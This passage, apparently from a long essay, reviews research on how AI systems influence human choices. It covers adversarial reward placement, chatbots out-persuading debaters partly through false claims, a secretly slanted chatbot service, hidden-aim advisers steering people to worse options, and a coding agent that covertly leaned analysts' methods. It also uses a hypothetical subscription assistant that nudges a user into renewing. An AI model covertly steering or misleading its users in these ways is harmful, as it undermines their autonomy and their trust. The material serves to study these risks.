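These experiments reach only the first of the four degrees of influence. Players had no considered judgement about which square to click, so the adversary swayed their responses without overriding anything they would have stood by. Dezfouli, who worked at the Australian science agency CSIRO, called the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering" (CSIRO, 2021). How large the implications are depends on how much of the laboratory set-up a system could reproduce in ordinary life.

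To exploit patterns in human choice, a learning system would need to predict accurately how people behave in situations it has created. A model trained to imitate people learns from ordinary play, but an adversary may push players into situations that rarely arise there. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge this problem and kept their networks small partly because of it. They suggest that researchers could collect new data from people playing against the adversary, retrain the model and try again.

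A larger model does not necessarily imitate people better. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur, a large language model that other researchers had trained on human data from 160 experiments. In one game, the better of two options became the worse one after 50 turns. Centaur predicted a player's next choice well when given the player's earlier choices. When it played the whole game itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice has a similar defect, since it is usually right about the next turn but never switches options when it plays by itself. An adversary trained against such a model would learn tactics that fail on people who do switch.

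Other imitations of people have been accurate enough to train a program that works with real players. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used the same method to help people cooperate. In their game, a manager hands out money from a shared pool to four players, who each decide how much to put back. Whatever they put back grows by 40 per cent, but the game ends if the pool runs dry. The researchers trained a program to be the manager, using imitations of people as players, and scored it by how much the group took home. With real players, the groups took home about 150 per cent more than under the best of three simple rules, close to the results with the imitations. After studying the program's behaviour, the researchers wrote a simple rule that did about as well in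 the next test and that players thought fairer.

A large company might not need an imitation. If ten million people each make 50 choices a day in an app, it can record 500 million choices a day and test tactics directly on its users. It may not even have to experiment. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) shows how a program can learn to influence people from old records alone. The study used a cooking game in which two players prepare soup together. None of the records showed one player successfully steering another in the way the new tasks required. But if a player puts a plate on the counter in some games, and a player picks up a plate because it is close in others, a program can combine the two and work out that leaving a plate next to its partner will get the partner to serve the soup. A company could therefore produce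 a manipulative program even if nothing in its records looked like manipulation.

Researchers have also begun to use simulated people to train conversational programs. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a program that is rewarded whenever a simulated listener's beliefs move in the desired direction. Its tactics also worked on simulated listeners that were not used in its training. However, all of these listeners were language models, and the poor transfer between Q-learning players and the model that imitated people is a reason not to assume that the tactics would work on humans.

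The influence would also have to keep working as people gained experience of it. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) reports a study in which a self-driving car tried to get human drivers to slow down for it. The car had some success at first, but by the last encounter the 30 people who took part in person were yielding significantly less. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) attributes such failures to modelling a person as someone who always reacts in the same way. Koster and colleagues, by contrast, found that groups who played three games in a row with the program as manager earned more in the third game than in the first.

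One likely reason for the difference is that Koster's players gained by going along with the manager, whereas the drivers only lost time. If so, experience strengthens influence that benefits people and weakens influence that causes losses they can see. Hidden losses are more worrying because a player who never finds the rewards on the other square cannot learn what she has missed, however long she plays.

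An agent can hide the downsides of a choice only if it controls what the person sees. In the two-option game, every reward came from the adversary, and the player could not look up the reward for the other square. Some products come fairly close to that level of control. A dating app selects which profiles its user sees, and she cannot compare them with the ones it leaves out. The subscription assistant has less control, since its user can read her bank statement and talk to her sister.

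People also care more about their money and friends than about squares on a screen. Raising the chance that someone chooses the target from 50 to 70 per cent changes the odds from 1:1 to 7:3, which multiplies them by about 2.3. Suppose, as a guess, that a program could multiply the odds of any choice by that much. If the user who has decided to cancel would otherwise accept an offer to renew 5 per cent of the time, the program would raise this to about 11 per cent, so she would still refuse most of the time.

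But the assistant can make its offer every evening, and she only has to accept once. The chance that she refuses on all 30 of 30 evenings would fall from about 21 per cent to about 3 per cent. This calculation treats each evening as a fresh decision, which exaggerates the danger for someone whose mind is made up, because a person who has refused 20 times will probably refuse again. The calculation is more realistic for someone whose resolve depends on how her day went.

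## Whether conversation can change what people believe and do

The adversary in the two-option game could only place rewards. An assistant that talks can also give its user reasons, answer her objections and tell her things she did not know. Several large experiments have measured how much such conversations change people's political opinions, and a few have tested whether people then act differently. The immediate effects are far larger than those of the campaign advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested, but they shrink over the following months.

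### A contest with expert persuaders

Researchers at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, organised the contest in which chatbots beat champion debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which chatbots or human persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations.

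In the first three experiments, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much she agreed with one of ten statements about British policy. A website then paired her with a chatbot or a human persuader without telling her which. They exchanged typed messages, typically for 14 minutes, and then she rated the statement again. A control group chatted with a program about something unrelated to politics.

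The researchers tried hard to find humans who could win. They began with randomly chosen online workers, then held a tournament among 1,154 such workers and invited the best. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose which issues to argue about, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered a top prize of £1,000. The researchers also recruited canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

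| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved people | Chatbots' lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The chatbots moved people by about 13 points on average, and the debaters by about two-thirds as much. Individual talent made little difference, and no online worker or debater had an individual estimated effect as large as the chatbots' average. Among people who had opposed a statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking with a chatbot, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human, depending on the group.

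Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours to study the chatbot. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see how persuasive each of their own conversations had been, and look up what the chatbot would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the chatbots' effect was still 4.1 points larger.

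A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas a chatbot produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the chatbots to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the chatbots no longer did better than the coached debaters. So the chatbots seem to have won by writing more, and there is little sign that they understood people better.

Humans may be more persuasive elsewhere than they were in the contest. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer, and they were trying to persuade strangers. The chatbots' lead is also recent. Tadepalli cites an analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was, on average, about as persuasive as humans, though the results varied widely with the model and whether it held a conversation.

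### Why more claims persuade more

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the chatbots' lead to the number of checkable claims they make, such as a statistic or the result of a policy in another country. An unrestricted chatbot made about 37 such claims per conversation and a slowed-down one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far opinions moved. After the researchers controlled for the number of claims, whether the persuader was an AI made no detectable difference.

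Participants' ratings fit this explanation. The slowed-down chatbots' ratings fell most for how strong their arguments seemed and how much people felt they had learned. Their ratings for making people feel understood fell only about half as much.

The evidence is indirect, though, because restricting the chatbots changed the length and timing of their messages as well as the number of claims. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested the role of facts more directly, in an experiment on conspiracy beliefs. The chatbot persuaded much less when it was told not to use evidence. Asking it to be brief cut its claims by about a third but caused no detectable loss of persuasion. Facts therefore seem to matter, but adding more of them may not always help.

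Adding more claims also seems to bring diminishing returns. In the expert contest, going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each doubling. At that rate, another 2.6 points would take 74 claims. The chatbots already wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, so they would have to write nearly 4,000, and few people would read that much in a quarter of an hour. If the chatbots' advantage comes from making more claims, it is limited by how fast people can read.

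Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little weight. A longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people may take many arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them. In the first two cases the listener is responding to what the chatbot told her, but in the third she is responding to the number of arguments rather than to good reasons. The data do not show which explanation is right.

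### Model size, training and tailoring

In earlier experiments published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) examined what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues.

Larger models persuaded people somewhat more. Using ten times as much computing power in the main stage of training was associated with an extra 1.6 points. Later training, which developers use to shape how a model behaves, seemed to matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were similar in size but differed in this later training were 3.5 points apart.

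The researchers also optimised models to persuade, using a method like the one Dezfouli and colleagues used in their games. They trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models and less than one point to that of commercial ones. One small open model went from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o, so a persuader does not need a large company's resources. The gains might be bigger if the program could also choose between strategies, since it only chose between replies written under the same instructions.

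Some chatbots knew a person's initial opinion and her reasons for it, and some were trained on details such as age, gender and party. Simon says this tailoring did little, and on average it added 0.4 points to the effect. Chatbots that appealed to the listener's moral values, or drew out her own experiences as some canvassers do, persuaded less than chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling chatbots to provide facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

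These results count against Rosenberg's fear that a chatbot would persuade people by finding each person's weak spot, at least in a first conversation about politics. But none of these chatbots could watch the person's face or use what the person had confided over months.

A conversation with an AI model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. However, *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which neither conversations nor highly customised messages did better than a single basic argument.

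In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could influence people's choice between candidates, on which Kalla and Broockman had found that campaign contact had no effect on average. They randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates in a national election. According to Tadepalli, the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. The chatbots again relied mainly on facts and evidence. They were even more persuasive about a proposal to legalise psychedelics in Massachusetts, an issue that divided the parties less. The news site PsyPost reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points.

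Comparisons with advertisements, however, overstate chatbots' persuasive advantage because conversations take longer. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, some participants chatted with a program for up to 500 seconds, while others watched a 30- to 60-second video. People who give a campaign about ten times as much attention have more opportunity to change their minds.

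### True and false claims

In the *Science* experiments, a program checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. The more persuasive chatbots were often less accurate. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o got 62 per cent of its claims right, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. In such a conversation, the chatbot would make about 22 claims, six or seven of them inaccurate.

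The falsehoods were probably a side effect of making so many claims, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up its facts.

But listeners did not penalise false claims either. In the expert contest, inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones were, and just as strongly with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. People who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to say their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

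This fits poorly with Mercier's theory of open vigilance. In his defence, checking a statistic from memory is harder than judging whether a neighbour is honest. Some of the false claims may also have been figures that were only slightly wrong and didn't affect the argument, so a listener would lose little by missing them.

People seem to notice the truth to some extent on questions that have a right answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models won over people who disagreed with them in 81 per cent of conversations when the models argued for the true answer, and in 71 per cent when they argued for a false one. The figures for human persuaders were 59 and 34 per cent. Human persuaders seem to have depended much more on being right, though the comparison is rough because they took part in only one of the four experiments.

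### Less arguing back

People may also resist less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were led to believe that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

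Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI cannot change its mind. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, and many thought its position was fixed or that it had no real opinions. When people disagree with a friend, they look for objections partly to win the friend over, and finding them also helps them keep their own view. They see little point in looking for objections when they disagree with a machine.

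This probably explains little of the chatbots' lead in the expert contest, where the researchers did not reveal who was a machine, although instant replies of 294 words must have given many of the chatbots away. It is more relevant to assistants in daily use, because their users know they are talking to a machine. It also suggests that AI could weaken people's reasoning without tricking them, since a listener who does not bother to object has not fully weighed what she hears. However, most people do not feel strongly about when they exercise, and they may argue harder over a decision that matters to them.

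### Signing petitions and giving money

Changing an answer on a 100-point scale takes little effort, so researchers have also asked people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a petition website. In two experiments with 14,779 people, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

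The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between a version's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures was close to zero in both experiments, though with only 15 versions in one and eight in the other, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue changed opinions most but had the smallest effect on signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them step by step from shared values to a pledge added 20.6. A chatbot that could combine all the methods added 23.7.

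Some of these methods seem more manipulative than listing facts. Salespeople have long asked for small agreements so that a later refusal feels inconsistent, but a person learns nothing new about nuclear weapons or pigs from having agreed earlier. The chatbots were also instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, which Susser and colleagues could reasonably call hidden influence.

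Yet the effect on signatures was mostly among people who already supported the petition, while the effect on opinions was mostly among those who did not. Many of the extra signers therefore did something they already favoured but had not got round to doing. This is close to the opposite of subverting their will, even if the method was manipulative.

The fourth experiment in the expert contest compared a chatbot with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Those who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with the chatbot gave 21.3 pence more. The chatbot was instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves, so in this case information did seem to move people to act.

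Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that people may decide differently about real donations than about fractions of a pound. The objection is fair, since a street canvasser usually asks for much more than a pound and also has to get people to stop.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the expert contest to rate the same statements again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who did, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 to keep or give away, and neither the chatbot nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on what they gave.

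Much of the loss probably comes early. In the *Science* experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, while only about 14 per cent of the chatbots' effect in the expert contest remained at the later follow-up. Even so, two points is notable months after a single 15-minute chat, because participants could hear about the same issue from many other sources in the meantime. The lasting effect also makes it less likely that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

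An assistant would talk to its user many times. Suppose each conversation moved her by 10 points, and 40 per cent of the accumulated shift remained after a month. With one conversation a month, the shift would level off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. With one a week, about 81 per cent would remain by the next conversation, and the shift would level off at a little over 50 points.

The weekly figure is almost certainly too high, because a fifth conversation on the same subject would mostly repeat the first four. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Until someone tests this, the decay they measured is weak evidence about a program in daily use, though it is good evidence about strangers who talk once.

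### Persuasion or subversion

Most of what these chatbots did looks like ordinary persuasion. They offered information that people could reject. A woman who changes her mind about the voting system because she has learned how another one works would normally stand by the change, even after thinking about how it came about.

False claims are harder to defend. A chatbot that produces whatever supports its side, regardless of whether it is true, closely fits Klenk's description of careless influence. Scoring a chatbot by how far it moves opinions does little to favor true claims, since false ones seem to work about as well. The listener does use her reasoning, but she has no time to check the claims, which arrive about every 23 seconds (37 in 14 minutes).

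Researchers could find out how much of the change people would reject once they knew how it happened. After the second rating, they could tell participants which claims were false and what the chatbot's instructions had been, then ask them to rate the statement a third time to see how much of the shift disappeared. Any shift that remained would look like honest persuasion.

The petitions and donations belong mainly to the first degree of influence, in which a single response is tilted. Few people have a considered judgement about how much of an unexpected pound to keep. The changes of opinion reach the second degree for some people, since nearly half of those who had opposed a statement came to agree with it. However, some of them may never have thought much about the issue, and most of the average effect later disappeared. None of these experiments bears much on the third and fourth degrees,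 because the researchers did not try to keep anyone acting against a resolution, or test whether people could resist after being warned about what the chatbot was doing.

Even a brief change of mind can have lasting consequences. Suppose the subscription assistant gives its user 37 reasons to stay, several of them false, on the evening before she means to cancel, and she signs up for another year. In spring she will still be paying, even if she has forgotten all the reasons and once again thinks she is wasting her money.

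## Whether the effects carry over to everyday use

Most people use chatbots for help with tasks such as finding a recipe or fixing a spreadsheet. In the conversation experiments, researchers paid people to spend fifteen minutes discussing voting reform or nuclear weapons. A company that wanted to change its users' opinions would have to do so while they were using the chatbot for something else.

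In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) cite this clumsy case in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which tests what a subtler version could achieve.

### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The researchers built a chatbot service on existing language models and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. The other 1,738 used the ordinary version. At the end, 632 of those 1,738 had one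 conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

The secret instructions were mild. The chatbot was to add one or two sentences for or against a basic income, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits easily into talk about everyday matters.

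| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| In points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| In support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The effect of the hidden arguments is barely distinguishable from zero, about as large as the effect Coppock and colleagues found for a single campaign advertisement. The researchers detected no shift, and no sign of one building up, in seven weekly surveys during the study.

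### Few openings, and little movement

The first obstacle was exposing people to the argument. People in the secretly influenced group had about 65 conversations each on average, and basic income came up in about two. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. Even so, 40 per cent of the group never encountered it. There would have been even fewer chances to raise arguments on other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.3 per cent for immigration and 0.04 per cent for abortion.

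The second obstacle was that people who did meet the argument moved little. Being in the secretly influenced group raised the share who met it by 51 percentage points. If the instructions had no effect on anyone else, these people account for the whole average, and their own shift is roughly

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

Velez and colleagues put the effect at 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them were not persuaded more than others. This is a weak test, though, because the third of people with the most chances had only about one more persuasive conversation than the third with the fewest.

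The sentences that named basic income came to only about 54 words in a typical hidden attempt, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The hidden remarks also reached people who were thinking about something else, which seems to have mattered a good deal. A quiet slant can shift opinions when the conversation is already about the subject. In an earlier test on the same service, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, and for half of them it quietly took a favourable view. Opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

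Timing also exaggerates the gap between hidden and open persuasion. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many of the hidden remarks were weeks old by the final survey. In the experiments published in *Science*, about 40 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect of 0.36 would shrink to about 0.14, twice the shift among people who encountered the hidden argument. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later that could have checked this, but dropped it because the first effect was so small.

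The experiment also doesn't show what repeated full conversations would do. Each person received about two brief remarks in eight weeks, so the experiment mainly shows how hard it is to repeat a political message without being obvious.

### What users noticed

People in the secretly influenced group agreed more strongly than the control group that the chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them, by 0.12 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.13 and 0.14 points. These differences are small, but each is more than twice the shift in opinion, so a company that tried this would have lost more goodwill than it gained in agreement.

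The surveys included no question about what had given the chatbot away. The most likely clue was a remark about national policy at the end of an answer about something else. The researchers used a second language model to find closing paragraphs that seemed forced, and deleted them before anyone saw them, but this evidently didn't remove every sign. Arguing harder would probably have made matters worse. When Velez and colleagues generated openly persuasive replies to 437 of the same messages, a program that predicts which replies people like scored the less openly persuasive version higher in 67 per cent of pairs.

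Despite their doubts, people sent about as many messages as the control group and trusted the service about as much. The researchers paid them $4 for every week with at least ten conversations, so their continued use is poor evidence that ordinary customers would have stayed.

In some ways the experiment made persuasion easier than it would normally be. Attitudes to basic income should be easy to change, and the payments and suggested topics created extra chances to persuade. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a subject that divides the parties. In other ways the experiment made persuasion harder. The instructions were restrained, nobody had trained the models to persuade, and participants had used the service for only a month beforehand. Participants also knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive information, which may have made them wary. A company could instead bias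 its chatbot's answers on many subjects towards one political side. It would then have more chances to persuade people, but outsiders would also have more chances to find the bias.

### Looking for effects in public life

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as in experiments, somebody would have noticed its effects by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterm elections, with Republicans accounting for about 90 per cent. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

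Foreign propaganda has also had little success. None of the five covert operations described in OpenAI's first report on such uses of ChatGPT scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far these campaigns spread. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because they were getting no replies from other people.

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source and probably do not hold their beliefs very strongly.

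However, an effect of one or two points on an election result could easily go unnoticed within a four-point polling error, which has many possible causes. The failure of an advertisement made with AI also reveals little about how persuasive AI is in conversation. OpenAI could report only the propaganda operations it caught, and its first report dates from 2024, when chatbots were less persuasive than they are now.

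Successful covert influence goes unnoticed, but that could be used to explain away any lack of evidence. The eight-week experiment is more useful because the researchers knew who had received the hidden influence and could compare them with a control group. They found little effect, which supports Tadepalli on politics.

In another reply to him, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) agrees that the chatbots' lead over professionals probably does not extend beyond the laboratory, but stresses how hard it is to measure persuasive ability. Linch disputes his conclusion, however, and thinks AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders. Linch counts capturing attention and building relationships as part of the skill. On that view, the low response to campaign chatbots shows a current weakness that a better system might overcome.

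Tadepalli limits his claim to political and social media persuasion and excludes cases such as an AI manipulating the recommendations on a platform it controls. His evidence is mostly about unsolicited messages from outsiders, so it has much less bearing on advice that people request.

### Slanted advice

Researchers were already studying slanted advice before AI agents were common in offices. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (NeurIPS 2024), Li and Yin altered the reasons a program gave for its recommendations but not the recommendations themselves. In one of their four tasks, participants judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They saw the program's prediction and numbers indicating how much each fact about the defendant had counted towards it.

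Li and Yin first recorded how people responded to different explanations and trained a small neural network to predict their decisions. The network was right 65 to 79 per cent of the time across the four tasks. They then had a computer search for the numbers in an explanation that were most likely to produce a chosen answer, as long as those numbers still supported the program's original prediction. In the reoffending task, the chosen answer was that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not.

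When new participants saw altered explanations, their decisions became significantly less fair to the groups concerned, and they generally noticed nothing wrong. Explanations altered for a benign purpose improved decisions in most of the tasks, so the same technique could also help people. Like Dezfouli and colleagues, Li and Yin trained against a simulated person, but their method influenced people through slanted explanations rather than hidden rewards.

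Advice in conversation can have large effects too. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about matters such as choosing a fitness tracker or making up with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, such as a product that locks its buyer into a subscription. These advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 87 per cent of participants called an adviser with only the hidden aim helpful, and 79 per cent said the same of one that also used established influence tactics, compared with 97.5 per cent for a neutral adviser.

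These situations were invented, and people may be easier to steer when choosing a fitness tracker they will never wear. They would probably check more carefully before spending their own money. Still, the participants came to the advisers with the question, so the advisers did not have to wait for a chance to influence them.

### Experts and coin flips

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

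The data came from a fictional farming cooperative whose board was deciding whether to expand or close an advice service for farmers. The service was worth keeping only if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes four choices the analysts faced. They could measure productivity as crops per hectare or per unit of operating costs, and compare farms by their levels or by how they had changed. They could include all the members or only those enrolled, and weight farms equally or by output. Both options were defensible for each choice, but the choices could move the result across the board's threshold.

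A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each of these four choices and for the final recommendation. The analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, falsify nothing and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

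The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time on the four analytical choices, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

The agent had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. The direction in which it leaned on that recommendation made a difference of 17 points, which could be chance. But in a further analysis, its leans on the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or close the service, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. An agent may therefore be able to influence a conclusion by influencing the method, without arguing for the conclusion.

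When the analysts later justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. These results are weaker evidence of self-deception than they may seem, because an analyst who has heard a good reason for measuring crops per hectare will naturally give that reason when asked, and people often don't mention which colleague suggested it.

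It was also reasonable to follow the agent, since both options were sound and it gave true reasons for the one it favoured. The agent may also have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports serious flaws in 6 per cent of analyses done with the agent and 55 per cent of those done without it. That comparison is shaky, however, because only 11 people worked without the agent and they had chosen to do so, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), another Chinese report. The study is strong evidence that an agent can settle questions on which experts have no firm view, and some evidence that it can change views they have already formed. Herdağdelen and colleagues did not test whether it could get experts to accept a method they would reject on reflection.

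Experience, education and self-rated skill gave the analysts no reliable protection, as IT之家 also reports. In a smaller study, expertise did affect how people used an AI agent. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent on a company's data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, even though this meant finishing less. The two results are compatible because knowledge of statistics helps a person catch mistakes, and neither option in the cooperative's case was a mistake.

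### Why work differs from politics

The simplest difference is how often the subject comes up. In the last week of September 2026, with the midterm elections approaching, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation, according to figures cited by Velez and colleagues. Even a chatbot that swayed everyone who asked would have influenced few voters. By contrast, an analyst's coding agent faces a choice of method in almost every project.

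Advice is probably also more effective when people have asked for it. Someone who asks for a recommendation is already paying attention, may be undecided and has to choose something before continuing. The experiments can't prove that this explains the difference, because they also varied in subject, length and how settled people's opinions were. A better test would give the same slanted argument to people who had asked for advice and to people who had not.

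Slanted advice is also harder to notice than a remark about basic income in an answer about a household budget, because people expect an adviser to make recommendations. If the user of the subscription assistant asks it to find savings in her budget, it could compare her expenses by what she pays for each hour they save her, a reasonable measure that happens to make the subscription look cheap. She might find the argument sensible, adopt it as her own and keep paying.

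Reading the conversation might not reveal the slant either. Each analyst in Anthropic's experiment received a sound argument for a sound option, and the researchers could detect the agent's influence only by comparing people whose coins had landed differently. If an agent leaned the same way for everyone, analysts in separate teams would tend to reach the same answer, and each might take the others' agreement as independent confirmation.

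## Whether emotional attachment gives a system influence

The analysts in Anthropic's experiment followed an agent whose advice was sound. People also follow advice because they are fond of whoever gives it, and many now talk to chatbots that companies market as friends or romantic partners. Discussions of these products often conflate three claims: that people become attached to chatbots, that attachment changes what they do, and that a system could use it to get them to act against their own judgement. A person can be attached to something without obeying it. Researchers have good evidence that some people become attached and some evidence that this affects behaviour, but hardly any experiments test the third claim.

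### Fondness and attachment

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. According to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. About 93 per cent had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if all of the other 7 per cent had used AI as a companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have had a strong friendship in person.

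These figures measure use, but psychologists define attachment more narrowly. An attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, feels safer exploring the world because of them, and suffers when they are apart. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues compared 12 studies of robots and chatbots with this definition. They concluded that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct addiction. In their view, seeking reassurance from a chatbot is a disorder only if the person loses control of the habit, neglects other parts of her life or carries on despite harm.

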